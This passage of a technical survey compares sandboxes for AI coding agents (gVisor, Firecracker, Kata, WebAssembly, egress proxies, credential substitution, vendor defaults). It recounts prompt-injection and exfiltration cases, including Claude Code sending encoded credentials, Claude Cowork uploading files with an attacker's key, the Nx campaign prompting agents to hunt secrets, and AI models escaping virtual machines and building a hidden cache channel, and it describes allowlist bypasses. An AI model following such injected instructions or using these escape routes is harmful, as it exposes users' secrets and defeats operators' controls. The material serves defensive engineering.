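The most exposed part of Firecracker is the code that imitates devices, because it processes requests that may come from hostile code. Firecracker imitates few devices, which keeps this code small. The design in *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker partly for this reason and partly for its "vsock" device, a direct connection between guest and host that lets the host choose which channels to offer.

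A cautious operator should assume that the attacker also controls the guest kernel. Two of the three microVM products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study ran the agent's code as the guest's administrator by default, with every capability. This is often reasonable because it lets the agent install packages freely, but it means the protection comes from the processor, KVM and the virtual machine monitor, and the guest kernel adds little.

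A product's settings can also expose more of the host to the agent's code. The study found that code inside arrakis, a product built on another monitor called Cloud Hypervisor, could open `/dev/kvm`, the device for creating virtual machines. Three harmless queries returned real answers, so hostile code could probably start a virtual machine inside the virtual machine. That would use complicated parts of the host's KVM that few agents need.

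### Kata Containers and WebAssembly

Kata Containers runs containers in virtual machines while letting people keep their existing container images and tools. Docker normally gives an image to a program called runc, which starts a process with the namespaces and other restrictions described earlier. Kata replaces runc with a program that boots a virtual machine with a small guest kernel, makes the image's files available inside it, and has a helper program in the guest start the container. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many computers, containers grouped into a unit called a pod normally share one virtual machine.

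Kata relies on a separate monitor to imitate devices. It can use Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU, which is older and can imitate far more hardware, so how much device code hostile programs can reach depends on the monitor. Kata can also share live folders between the host and the guest if the monitor supports it. In that case, when `pytest` opens `prices.csv`, the guest kernel forwards the request to a service on the host, which opens the real file. This lets a developer see the agent's changes immediately, but it also lets hostile code attack the sharing service.

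WebAssembly isolates code without a second kernel. It is a format for compiled programs, and a program in this format, called a module, can't make system calls. It can only compute on its own block of memory and call functions that the host program passes in. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Willison, 2026) summarises a guide by Luis Cardoso, which accordingly puts WebAssembly in its own category, separate from containers, gVisor and microVMs.

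To let a module read `prices.csv`, the host program passes in a function for opening files and a handle to the project folder. WASI, a standard set of such functions, requires the module to give a path relative to that handle. The WebAssembly runtime, the software that runs the module, checks that the path doesn't lead out of the folder and then opens the file through the host's kernel. Without the handle, the module can't request the file. If the host program passes in no network function, the module has no network access, even without a firewall rule.

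This is an unusually strict form of denial by default, and it suits a small generated program with one input and one output, like the table summary in the earlier contract example. It works poorly for `pytest` because someone must first compile Python and any packages with native code to WebAssembly, and the original WASI functions can't start another program. An agent that needs a shell, Git and a compiler needs an environment closer to a Linux machine.

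### What each boundary costs

Start-up time matters most when an agent runs many short commands. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as "in the low hundreds of milliseconds" and considers this fast enough to give every job its own machine. *Sandlock* gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python command, for which even a container's set-up can take disproportionately long. Both positions are reasonable because the first concerns whole jobs and the second concerns single commands. Booting one machine for a ten-minute task adds almost no time, but booting one for each command could make the agent several times slower.

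Kata has the drawbacks of a virtual machine as well as some of its own. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that Kata uses more resources than Docker and takes longer to start. The paper traces the project back to Intel's Clear Containers.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The delay hardly mattered there because the agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model. It would probably matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project, since compiling involves reading thousands of files between model calls.

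Memory use is harder to compare because it depends largely on how much each product allocates to its guests. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the Firecracker product e2b gave a guest about 0.5 GB by default, while arrakis gave one about 19 GB. These allocations don't measure how much memory virtualization itself wastes.

Running a real Linux kernel doesn't guarantee compatibility either. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of practical capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own product, each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. Since all five use microVMs, the difference must come mostly from how each product connects the guest to the developer's tools and files. *SideKernel* also notes that the products have different purposes and that its ranking holds only for the barriers it tested.

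| | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata Containers | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must work correctly | Sentry, Gofer, host's kernel | Firecracker, host's kernel including KVM, processor | Chosen monitor, Kata's software on the host, any file-sharing service, host's kernel, processor | Runtime and its compiler, every function passed in, host's kernel |
| What remains exposed to hostile code | The Sentry's system calls; 84 host calls behind them | KVM and a few imitated devices; 55 host calls behind them | KVM, the chosen monitor's devices, any file-sharing service | The runtime and the functions passed in |
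| Start-up time | No second machine to boot | Low hundreds of milliseconds (*Tracekit Box*) | Longer than a Docker container | No kernel to boot, though compiling a large module takes time |
| Memory | Two extra processes per sandbox | The guest's own allocation; about 0.5 GB by default in e2b | The guest's own allocation; more than Docker | The module's own block plus the runtime |
| Compatibility | Most Linux programs, with gaps such as `io_uring` | Linux programs that need no special hardware | Most container images | Only programs compiled for it |
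| What an attacker gains if the boundary fails | The Sentry's rights, including access to shared files | Firecracker's rights on the host, or the whole host through a flaw in KVM | The monitor's or sharing service's rights, or the whole host through KVM | The rights of the program that runs the module |

The last row depends on whether other barriers surround the boundary. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which confines the Firecracker process to its own folder and namespaces before the guest starts. An attacker who takes over Firecracker then faces roughly the process restrictions described earlier. WebAssembly runtimes often have no second barrier. If the runtime is part of the agent's own software, a flaw in the runtime can expose everything that software holds, including credentials.

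Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tried 28 ways of learning about the host from inside each sandbox. The Firecracker and libkrun products revealed nothing, arrakis revealed the processor model, and gVisor revealed the total memory and the machine's product name. The container revealed ten details, including the serial numbers of the disks. Such details don't let an attacker escape the sandbox, but they can help in choosing an escape method.

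### Flaws in the boundary and delays in fixing them

All these boundaries are at least partly software, and people keep finding flaws in them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 in five engines, the components that do the isolating. runc had four, all of which could help code escape to the host. gVisor had three, none of which was an escape. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and three of those four could contribute to an escape, though nobody had published a complete attack on Firecracker. One of Firecracker's two flaws was in the jailer, the program meant to limit the damage.

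libkrun, the engine behind the product microsandbox, had no published flaws. The study sensibly declines to count this in its favour. libkrun has no public fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program malformed inputs automatically to find flaws, so there may simply have been little searching. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor had a fuzzing program for its disk device, but its public tests only checked that the program compiled and never ran it. A security researcher from another project, Qubes OS, later found a serious flaw in that device by reading the code.

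Hosts are only protected once a fix reaches them, so the study measured two different delays.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined two delays. The first is the time an engine takes to fix a flaw. They compared the date of each public security notice with the date of the first release that contained the fix. The second is the time a sandbox product takes to adopt the fixed engine. These products usually "pin" their engine, meaning they install one specific version until a developer changes the setting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov read each product's public code and installation instructions to find which version a new user would get in May 2026, and how old that choice was.

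The typical engine delay for runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor was zero days. According to the study, this is a poor measure of how fast their developers work. They receive reports privately and publish the notice and the fix on the same day, so the measurement starts when the work is already finished. gVisor's delays were negative, with fixes for its four most recent flaws available 165 to 458 days before the public notice.

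Adoption of fixes varied much more. gVisor is both engine and product, so its users get fixes with each release. Microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months. Daytona, the container product, normally installs runc together with Docker, and the version it got had all the recent fixes. A user who installed runc from Ubuntu's standard packages would have lacked the fixes for three escape flaws, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add.

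arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while the engine published 12 newer releases. The study's summary sets this number beside the engines' zero, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. An old version isn't dangerous on every day of its life. Fixes for two serious flaws had been available for 90 days and 7 days, and those are the fairer numbers to compare with zero. Ninety days is still far too long for a sandbox that runs hostile code.

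e2b's self-hosted version needs even more care. The study states that its default version of Firecracker, 1.14.1, had not changed for 399 days. That date seems too early, since the project's next relevant fix arrived in version 1.14.4 almost a year later. The safer finding is that a fix for a serious Firecracker flaw had been available for 44 days without reaching e2b's default. For e2b's cloud service, outsiders can't see which version it runs.

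The study covered five products on one date, and any of them may have been updated since. It tried no attacks, so it can't show how often an old version leads to an escape. Still, the choice of engine doesn't predict how current a product is. daytona had the weakest isolation but up-to-date fixes, while arrakis had a stronger boundary with known vulnerabilities. Anyone choosing a sandbox should ask who updates the engine and how quickly.

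Fast updates don't remove the risk. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model testing an ordinary QEMU virtual machine escaped it three times. It first used known flaws and finally, on the newest code, unknown ones. OpenAI's own test agents also found virtual machine escapes, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

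### What a separate kernel leaves open

Even a flawless boundary protects only what is outside the virtual machine. If a developer shares a project folder with the machine as writable, the folder is as exposed as it was under Landlock, and the agent can still plant a Git script in it. Copying the project in and the changes back out avoids accidental damage to the original, but a harmful script can come back with the other changes unless a person or a tool checks them. Roy's problem with the compiler also remains, because the build needs the secret source files inside the guest.

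Virtual machines on the same computer share its hardware and can sometimes pass signals through it. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported tests in which OpenAI's agents did this when asked to.

The most common gap comes from the access an agent needs for its task, which often includes a login token and a network connection. If the token allows its holder to delete cloud storage, hostile code can do so from inside a virtual machine without attacking the boundary, because the cloud service receives an ordinary, valid request. Geiger (2026), in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, argues that neither Red Hat's virtual-machine containers nor NVIDIA's OpenShell, which checks outgoing requests against a policy, is sufficient alone.

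## Controlling network access and credentials

A virtual machine doesn't stop hostile code from using a valid login token over a permitted connection. An operator can limit the damage by restricting where the code sends data and keeping the real credentials outside the sandbox. Both measures need a trusted program to handle the sandbox's traffic, and that program can check only the traffic it can read.

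### From no network to a list of domains

The strictest setting is no network at all. The launcher starts the worker in an empty network namespace, or in a virtual machine without a network card, so every attempt to connect fails and nobody has to maintain a list or trust a proxy. Many tasks can run this way because the harness can call the model from outside the sandbox and run only the commands inside it. A strict default doesn't have to mean more interruptions. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default, and Anthropic reports that introducing the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

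Installing packages is the usual obstacle to restricting network access. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, treats installation as a separate stage. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a kit (a package that sets up an agent) has one list of domains allowed during installation and another of domains allowed while the agent runs. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops adding credentials to requests for domains that only installation needed.

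If the agent needs the network while it works, the next option is a proxy with a list of permitted domains. The sandbox can connect only to the proxy, which runs outside it. To reach `https://pypi.org`, the main site for Python packages, a program asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`. If that name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address, connects and relays data in both directions. The program and the site encrypt the data with TLS, the protocol behind `https`, so the proxy can't read it.

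Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables. A DZone walkthrough shows these variables in a Docker sandbox, pointing to a port on the host. OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex also relied on such variables, and programs that ignored them escaped the network restriction. Docker closes that gap by sending all outgoing TCP traffic, including ordinary web connections, through the host even if a program ignores the variables.

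When a program hasn't explicitly requested the proxy, the proxy receives only a numeric address and has to find the site's name in the Client Hello, the message that opens a TLS connection. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), this message normally carries the name unencrypted. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real name in an inner message, so an observer may learn that a connection goes to the hosting company Cloudflare, but not which of its customers' sites the program is visiting. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added support for the standard in April 2026, so filters that depend on reading the name will probably become less reliable.

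Even a visible name doesn't prove which site the agent is reaching. Many sites share servers, and once the connection is open, the encrypted request can be for a different site on the same server. Docker acknowledges that blocking by name has limits when an allowed and a denied site share an address.

An allowlist also protects only the kinds of traffic it covers, as two Docker Sandboxes flaws published in June 2026 show. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a version that applied the list to web traffic but not to name lookups, which also send messages outside the sandbox and so could leak data. The official record, MITRE's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), refers readers to release 0.33.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw involving ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP when it created a network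 but didn't restore the block after its background service restarted. Docker lists the fix in the notes for a test version of 0.33.0. A tester should therefore try every protocol, and repeat the tests after a restart.

### Why Anthropic's pasted prompt succeeded

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code followed a prompt that an employee had been tricked into pasting, and sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate, but it shows how little the model resisted a request that looked routine. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

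Most defences fail here because they rely on judging the request, and this one came from the user. A permission prompt would have gone to the same employee who had already trusted the email. Scanning outgoing text for keys might have missed them, because the user's prompt included an instruction for Claude to encode them first.

Limits on files and egress don't require such judgement, so either would have been enough here. An operator still needs both, because a file limit can't protect material the agent needs for its task, such as the project's source code, and an egress limit can't help if the attacker can receive data through an allowed address.

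### Data leaving through an approved domain

The second situation arose in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Its proxy allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without them. Outside researchers reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, the credential that identifies an account to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved, so the files reached the attacker's account even though every barrier had worked as designed.

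A proxy has to read the encrypted request to tell this upload from a legitimate one. Normally, a site proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the program trusts. To let the proxy decrypt requests, the operator creates a private authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. When a program connects to `api.anthropic.com`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name, signed by the private authority. The program accepts the certificate and sends a request that the proxy can decrypt. The proxy checks the request, then sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle proxy because attackers use the same arrangement to spy on traffic.

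| Part of the request | Proxy that doesn't decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Address, port, size and timing | Visible | Visible |
| Name of the site | Usually visible, but only as the program states it | Visible, including the site named inside the request |
| Method and path, such as `POST /v1/files` | Hidden | Visible |
| Key or token, which identifies the account | Hidden | Visible |
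| Contents | Hidden | Visible, unless the sender encrypted them separately |

When a proxy decrypts traffic, some programs stop working because they accept only one particular certificate and refuse the proxy's. Others check whether a certificate has been withdrawn, and Docker had to publish a withdrawal list for its generated certificates before those programs would work. The proxy can also read every secret in the traffic it decrypts, which makes it an important part of the trusted computing base. One compromise is to decrypt only some connections. According to Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* documentation, Docker's proxy decrypts traffic to the sites for which it inserts credentials and leaves other connections encrypted end to end. Varlock offers an alternative to Docker's credential system, so it isn't a neutral source.

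Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to the virtual machine for that session, so it rejects an upload made with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers (the labelled fields at the start of a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine rather than on its servers because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The reasoning is sound, but the proxy shares a guest kernel with the code it is supposed to control, so hostile code that took over the guest might be able to get around it. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could presumably make the same check and be better protected.

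### What permission to reach a domain includes

Anthropic concluded that an entry on a domain allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. A proxy that checks only the domain name permits every request the site accepts. If `api.anthropic.com` accepts both model queries and file uploads, the proxy permits both for every account, including an attacker's. It also permits any function the site's owner adds later.

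An allowlist entry for GitHub, where developers store and share code, can permit more than an agent needs. The agent may need GitHub only to download a library, but anyone with an account can also publish files there. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how attackers did this in the "s1ngularity" campaign, named after the public repositories that held the stolen data. In August 2025, they released a malicious version of the build tool Nx. Its installation script prompted AI agents already on the victim's machine to search for files that might hold secrets. The script then used the GitHub login it found on the machine to upload what it had collected to new public repositories in the victim's account. The security firm GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, according to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*.

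The campaign didn't test any domain list, because the script ran with the victim's ordinary access. But a list that included GitHub would have allowed the uploads, and so would a check like Anthropic's, since the requests carried the victim's genuine login. The problem was the function the requests used, whereas in the Cowork case it was the account. A rule on methods and paths could have helped in the Cowork case only by blocking all file uploads, including the ones the user wanted. A proxy therefore needs to check both the function and the account used in each request to any site that can store or publish data.

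Rules about functions need careful writing. An agent allowed to use only `GET`, the method for fetching a page, can still send data out in the request's path or the query after it. The proxy also has to interpret each request the same way as the site that receives it. If the site ignores letter case and the proxy doesn't, a rule against `/upload` may miss `/Upload`. Docker made its matching ignore case in paths and queries in version 0.53.0, and told users to review any rules that depended on case.

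An operator can reasonably write detailed rules for one well-documented API, but hardly anyone would write them for all 205 domains listed in *Permission Denied*. It makes more sense to keep the list short and write detailed rules only for the few sites that accept uploads.

### A placeholder instead of the key

Egress rules are a poor last defence for a credential, because anyone who obtains a working key can use it from any computer. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried half of the Amazon cloud keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes. These keys were public, so a key stolen from one sandbox might stay unused for longer, but an operator still can't count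 on noticing the leak and cancelling the key in time.

With credential substitution, the worker never has the real key. Docker documents a version for "custom secrets", which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's protected password store. The developer also names the sites that may receive the key and can choose which request header will carry it.
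2. The sandbox starts with a random placeholder in an environment variable such as `API_KEY`.
3. A program in the sandbox reads the variable, puts the placeholder in the header as if it were the key, and sends an HTTPS request.
4. The proxy on the host decrypts the request. It checks that the sandbox may reach the site and that the site may receive this particular key.
5. If both checks succeed, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over its own encrypted connection.
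6. When the reply arrives, the proxy masks any copy of the key that it recognises before passing the reply to the sandbox.

If a malicious test file reads `API_KEY` and sends it to an attacker, the attacker receives a random string. The same would happen if an employee pasted in a prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise, as long as there were no real keys elsewhere in the sandbox.

Without the destination check in step 4, an attacker could have the proxy send the real key to any server the sandbox can reach. Docker substituted custom secrets that had no destination listed until version 0.51.0 in November 2026.

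Docker's proxy also limits the substitution to chosen headers and never changes the request body. Services often store or publish what they receive in the body, so if the proxy replaced placeholders there, an agent could expose the real key by putting a placeholder in a public comment. The proxy doesn't insert keys into unencrypted HTTP requests.

The masking in step 6 is less dependable. A service may send the key back by repeating the request's headers in an error message. Docker's proxy recognises the key in its original form and in three common encodings. It doesn't inspect WebSocket messages (which travel over a continuous two-way connection), and it can miss a key split across several fields. Docker states that the masking can't guarantee secrecy.

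Substitution prevents the worker from copying a key but not from using it, since the proxy adds a valid key to any request that meets its rules, including a request to delete data. If Docker also gives the sandbox access to the developer's key agent, hostile code can similarly use the agent to log in to Git servers for as long as the sandbox runs.

The credential should therefore permit as little as possible. In the Stony Brook study, bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but none used the keys with restricted permissions to run a model. Cowork keeps the user's own credentials on the host and gives each virtual machine a weaker token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login. By contrast, Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a scheduled Claude Code routine runs with every credential connected to the account.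 Pillar Security found that a malicious public GitHub issue could expose a cloud credential used by an automated Gemini agent and give an attacker access to the whole cloud project, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*.

Docker's handling of missing approvals suits unattended work. If a third-party kit requests a credential that nobody has approved, and nobody is there to answer the prompt, the sandbox starts without it. The credential stays on the host, though the task may fail as a result.

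### Failures at Vercel and Docker

Two flaws disclosed in late 2026 affected the controls in this section. Neither required the agent's code to break out of its virtual machine or container.

The first vulnerability was in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. A domain list is supposed to guarantee that data reaches only approved servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a way for data to reach an unapproved server through an approved one. The filter didn't block this because the sandbox itself never contacted the unapproved server.

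The flaw had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. According to AIR, Vercel had said it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to repair it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley and doesn't seem to have published an advisory, so the account relies on AIR, which has an interest in selling AI security. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Until there is a fix, a domain list in Vercel Sandbox is not enough to protect a secret that the code can read.

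The second flaw, CVE-2026-136998, was in Docker's credential substitution and broke the guarantee that the proxy sends a real key only to destinations approved for that key. Docker had said in June, in the notes for a test version of release 0.33.0, that it would drop credentials meant for unapproved domains. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on a BleepingComputer article, from version 0.43.0 the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and not the particular destination. A compromised third-party kit could therefore expose a key without a new request for approval.

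Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with an Anthropic test credential. PCQuest reports that the flaw affected 13 built-in services and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and for OAuth tokens (which a user obtains by signing in through a browser). An approval without destinations counts as no approval. Docker describes these rules in its current documentation but doesn't seem to have a separate public advisory. Anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version should update and replace the keys those kits could use.

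The old logs don't help much in deciding which keys to replace because, according to IT之家, they recorded only that the proxy had allowed a connection, not whether it had inserted a key. To investigate a leak, an operator needs a record of every insertion, including the credential's name and the destination that received it.

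## How laboratories, tool makers and evaluators sandbox agents today

A sandbox has to protect different things depending on where the agent's code runs. On a provider's servers, hostile code threatens the provider and its other customers. On a developer's laptop, it threatens the developer's files and logins. In a test or training run, there may be nothing valuable inside the sandbox, and the main danger is that the agent escapes. Vendors use the same few mechanisms in all three settings but configure them very differently, and some leave the sandbox off by default.

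### Code on a provider's servers

When a user of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, asks for something that requires running code, Claude runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Since nothing runs on the user's computer, Anthropic built this sandbox to protect its own infrastructure and to isolate customers from one another. The design has two limitations: Claude can't reach the user's files, and the container's file system lasts for only one session.

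Most of the work before the launch was conventional work on network settings, logins between internal services, and the software that starts and stops containers. Anthropic concentrated its review on the parts it had written itself, because attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years. The later Cowork upload case supports that choice, since the part that failed was Anthropic's own proxy. However, the company is reporting on its own products, and a component that "held" may just be one with no known breaches.

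OpenAI's cloud version of Codex splits each task into phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the set-up phase has network access and installs the software the task needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets the user configured, so a malicious instruction can't make the agent leak them. The agent starts after that, by default without network access.

This order doesn't protect the secrets during set-up. The malicious Nx package described earlier did its damage through an installation script, and such a script would run while both the secrets and the network were available. Users should therefore configure only the secrets that set-up needs, such as a token for downloading private packages.

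Companies that host their own agents have to make these choices themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises them to use isolated machines, separate users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs the harness separately from the code the model writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) explains that this separation keeps credentials away from that code. The separation also makes long tasks more reliable, because the toolkit can restore a lost sandbox from a snapshot.

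The toolkit has built-in support for seven sandbox services, including Daytona and E2B. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, Daytona used an ordinary container and E2B used Firecracker. A developer who switches services may therefore change the strength of the isolation without changing the agent's own code.

### From permission prompts to operating-system sandboxes

A coding agent on a developer's machine needs files, a shell and often a network connection, which an attacker also wants. Claude Code at first allowed reads and asked the user before every write, command or network connection. Anthropic considered this workable because the users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, and they approved about 93% of them.

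Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The approval rate for harmful requests would be more informative. But a person who approves thirteen requests for every one they reject will find it hard to keep reading carefully.

Codex users on Windows had a similar problem. Wiesen recalls that until OpenAI built a Windows sandbox, users could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

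Anthropic next added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code can run commands inside it largely without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures convenience and does not directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may still help security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

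Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that the agent is doing the wrong thing instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model review some requests in the user's place. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses some overeager actions, so Anthropic presents it as an addition to a sandbox. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Codex blocks the action if the review itself fails.

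A sandbox around commands also can't stop code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this problem. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

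### What coding agents allow by default

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains Codex's defaults. Commands can write in the workspace so that Codex doesn't have to ask about every edit. They can read almost anything the user can read, because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine. They have no network access, which prevents them from uploading what they read.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Letting an agent read widely is tolerable mainly because the network is off, so a developer who turns on unrestricted network access to install packages also makes every secret the agent can read easy to steal. Without the file limits, as Anthropic explained when it announced Claude Code's sandbox, a hijacked agent could escape and regain network access.

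When Codex runs locally, its sandbox restricts commands in the developer's existing environment. OpenAI decided against a virtual machine or container because many developers have customized their laptops over the years in ways that are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and some of their tools only work on the host.

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory: limiting network access, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. Codex's defaults come close to meeting all three. Even inside the workspace, Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, so a command can't directly add a Git hook or change Codex's project settings.

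OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves other ways to run code outside the sandbox. An agent could alter the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. Git often ignores the folder that holds installed packages, so the change might not appear in Git's list of modified files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the altered copy runs with the developer's full permissions.

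The table compares these defaults with those of Claude Code, xAI's Grok Build, Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open system for running agents under a policy. The main sources for Docker Sandboxes and OpenShell are Docker's *Isolation layers* and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. MCP servers are programs that offer an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

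| Product | On by default? | Isolation | Files | Network | What runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Code | No | Seatbelt or bubblewrap around shell commands | Reads almost everywhere; writes in the working folder | None until the user allows a domain | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux; a separate design on Windows | Reads almost everywhere; writes in the workspace and temporary folders, except protected settings | None | Commands that the user or a rule exempts; web search, which uses a stored index |
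| xAI Grok Build | No | Landlock or Seatbelt around the agent and its child processes | In the `workspace` profile: reads everywhere; writes in the current folder, `~/.grok/` and temporary folders | In the `workspace` profile: open | Web tools ignore the network block in stricter profiles |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Yes, the agent starts inside it | Container or virtual machine, with Landlock and seccomp | Listed paths only; working folder and `/tmp` writable | None until the operator lists a destination | Trusted supervisor and its proxy |
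| Docker Sandboxes | Yes, the agent starts inside it | MicroVM | Current folder shared, with write access | Listed destinations only, with some already on the list | Local MCP servers |

Claude Code and Grok Build leave their sandboxes off by default, so users who keep the default settings rely on permission rules and prompts. Anthropic's figures show that prompts are a weak safeguard.

Claude Code's built-in tools run outside the sandbox even when sandboxing is on. Anthropic leaves them out because they don't start arbitrary programs. That is defensible, but restricting commands to one website doesn't restrict the built-in web-fetching tool, which needs its own rule. Hooks and local MCP servers can run arbitrary code outside the sandbox.

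Grok Build confines the agent process itself, so its file limits cover more than Claude Code's do, but its network limits are less complete. The `strict` profile, which xAI recommends for untrusted projects, blocks the network for child processes on Linux. On macOS, it tightens file access but leaves the network open.

Grok Build also keeps `~/.grok/` writable under its sandboxed profiles so that it can save sessions. The same folder holds the file that selects the sandbox profile, so a hostile command could apparently edit that file and turn the sandbox off for the next session, unless an administrator has fixed the profile centrally. Saving sessions elsewhere would avoid this. xAI last updated its description in July 2026, so the product may have changed since.

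OpenShell has the strictest defaults of the five. It blocks every connection until an operator lists the destination and the program that may contact it. If that program's file changes while the sandbox runs, OpenShell refuses the connection. It won't start without a version of Landlock that can restrict a command's right to empty files, which Su and Wen's specification left out.

Some of OpenShell's other defaults are more permissive. An operator can write rules about individual web requests, for example to allow reading records but not deleting them. By default, NVIDIA's proxy logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them, so a forbidden deletion can succeed until the operator turns on enforcement. NVIDIA recommends using the default mode to learn what an agent needs, then switching to enforcement.

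Docker Sandboxes start agents with permission prompts switched off because, in Docker's words, "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". The microVM protects the rest of the computer, but the usual start command gives the agent write access to the current folder. The agent can then change Git hooks, build scripts and editor settings that later run on the host. Docker advises users to treat these files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger, and warns that changed Git hooks don't appear in `git diff`, which most developers would use to check.

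Docker's optional "clone mode" handles this better. It gives the agent read-only access to the project, and the agent edits a private copy inside the virtual machine. The changes reach the developer's copy only when the developer fetches and merges them. The agent can still read secrets stored in the project folder, including those in files that Git ignores.

Docker's *Default security posture* states that a sandbox blocks all outgoing TCP connections unless a rule allows the destination, but a new installation already has some rules. One allows every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which Docker warns covers many services besides AI models. Given what a single approved domain permitted in Cowork, most users should shorten the default list of allowed destinations.

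Codex can run without its sandbox, but OpenAI doesn't let its own staff use it that way. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators set these limits, so employees can't turn them off, even if they are persuaded by a prompt to try.

### Agent sandboxes inside containers

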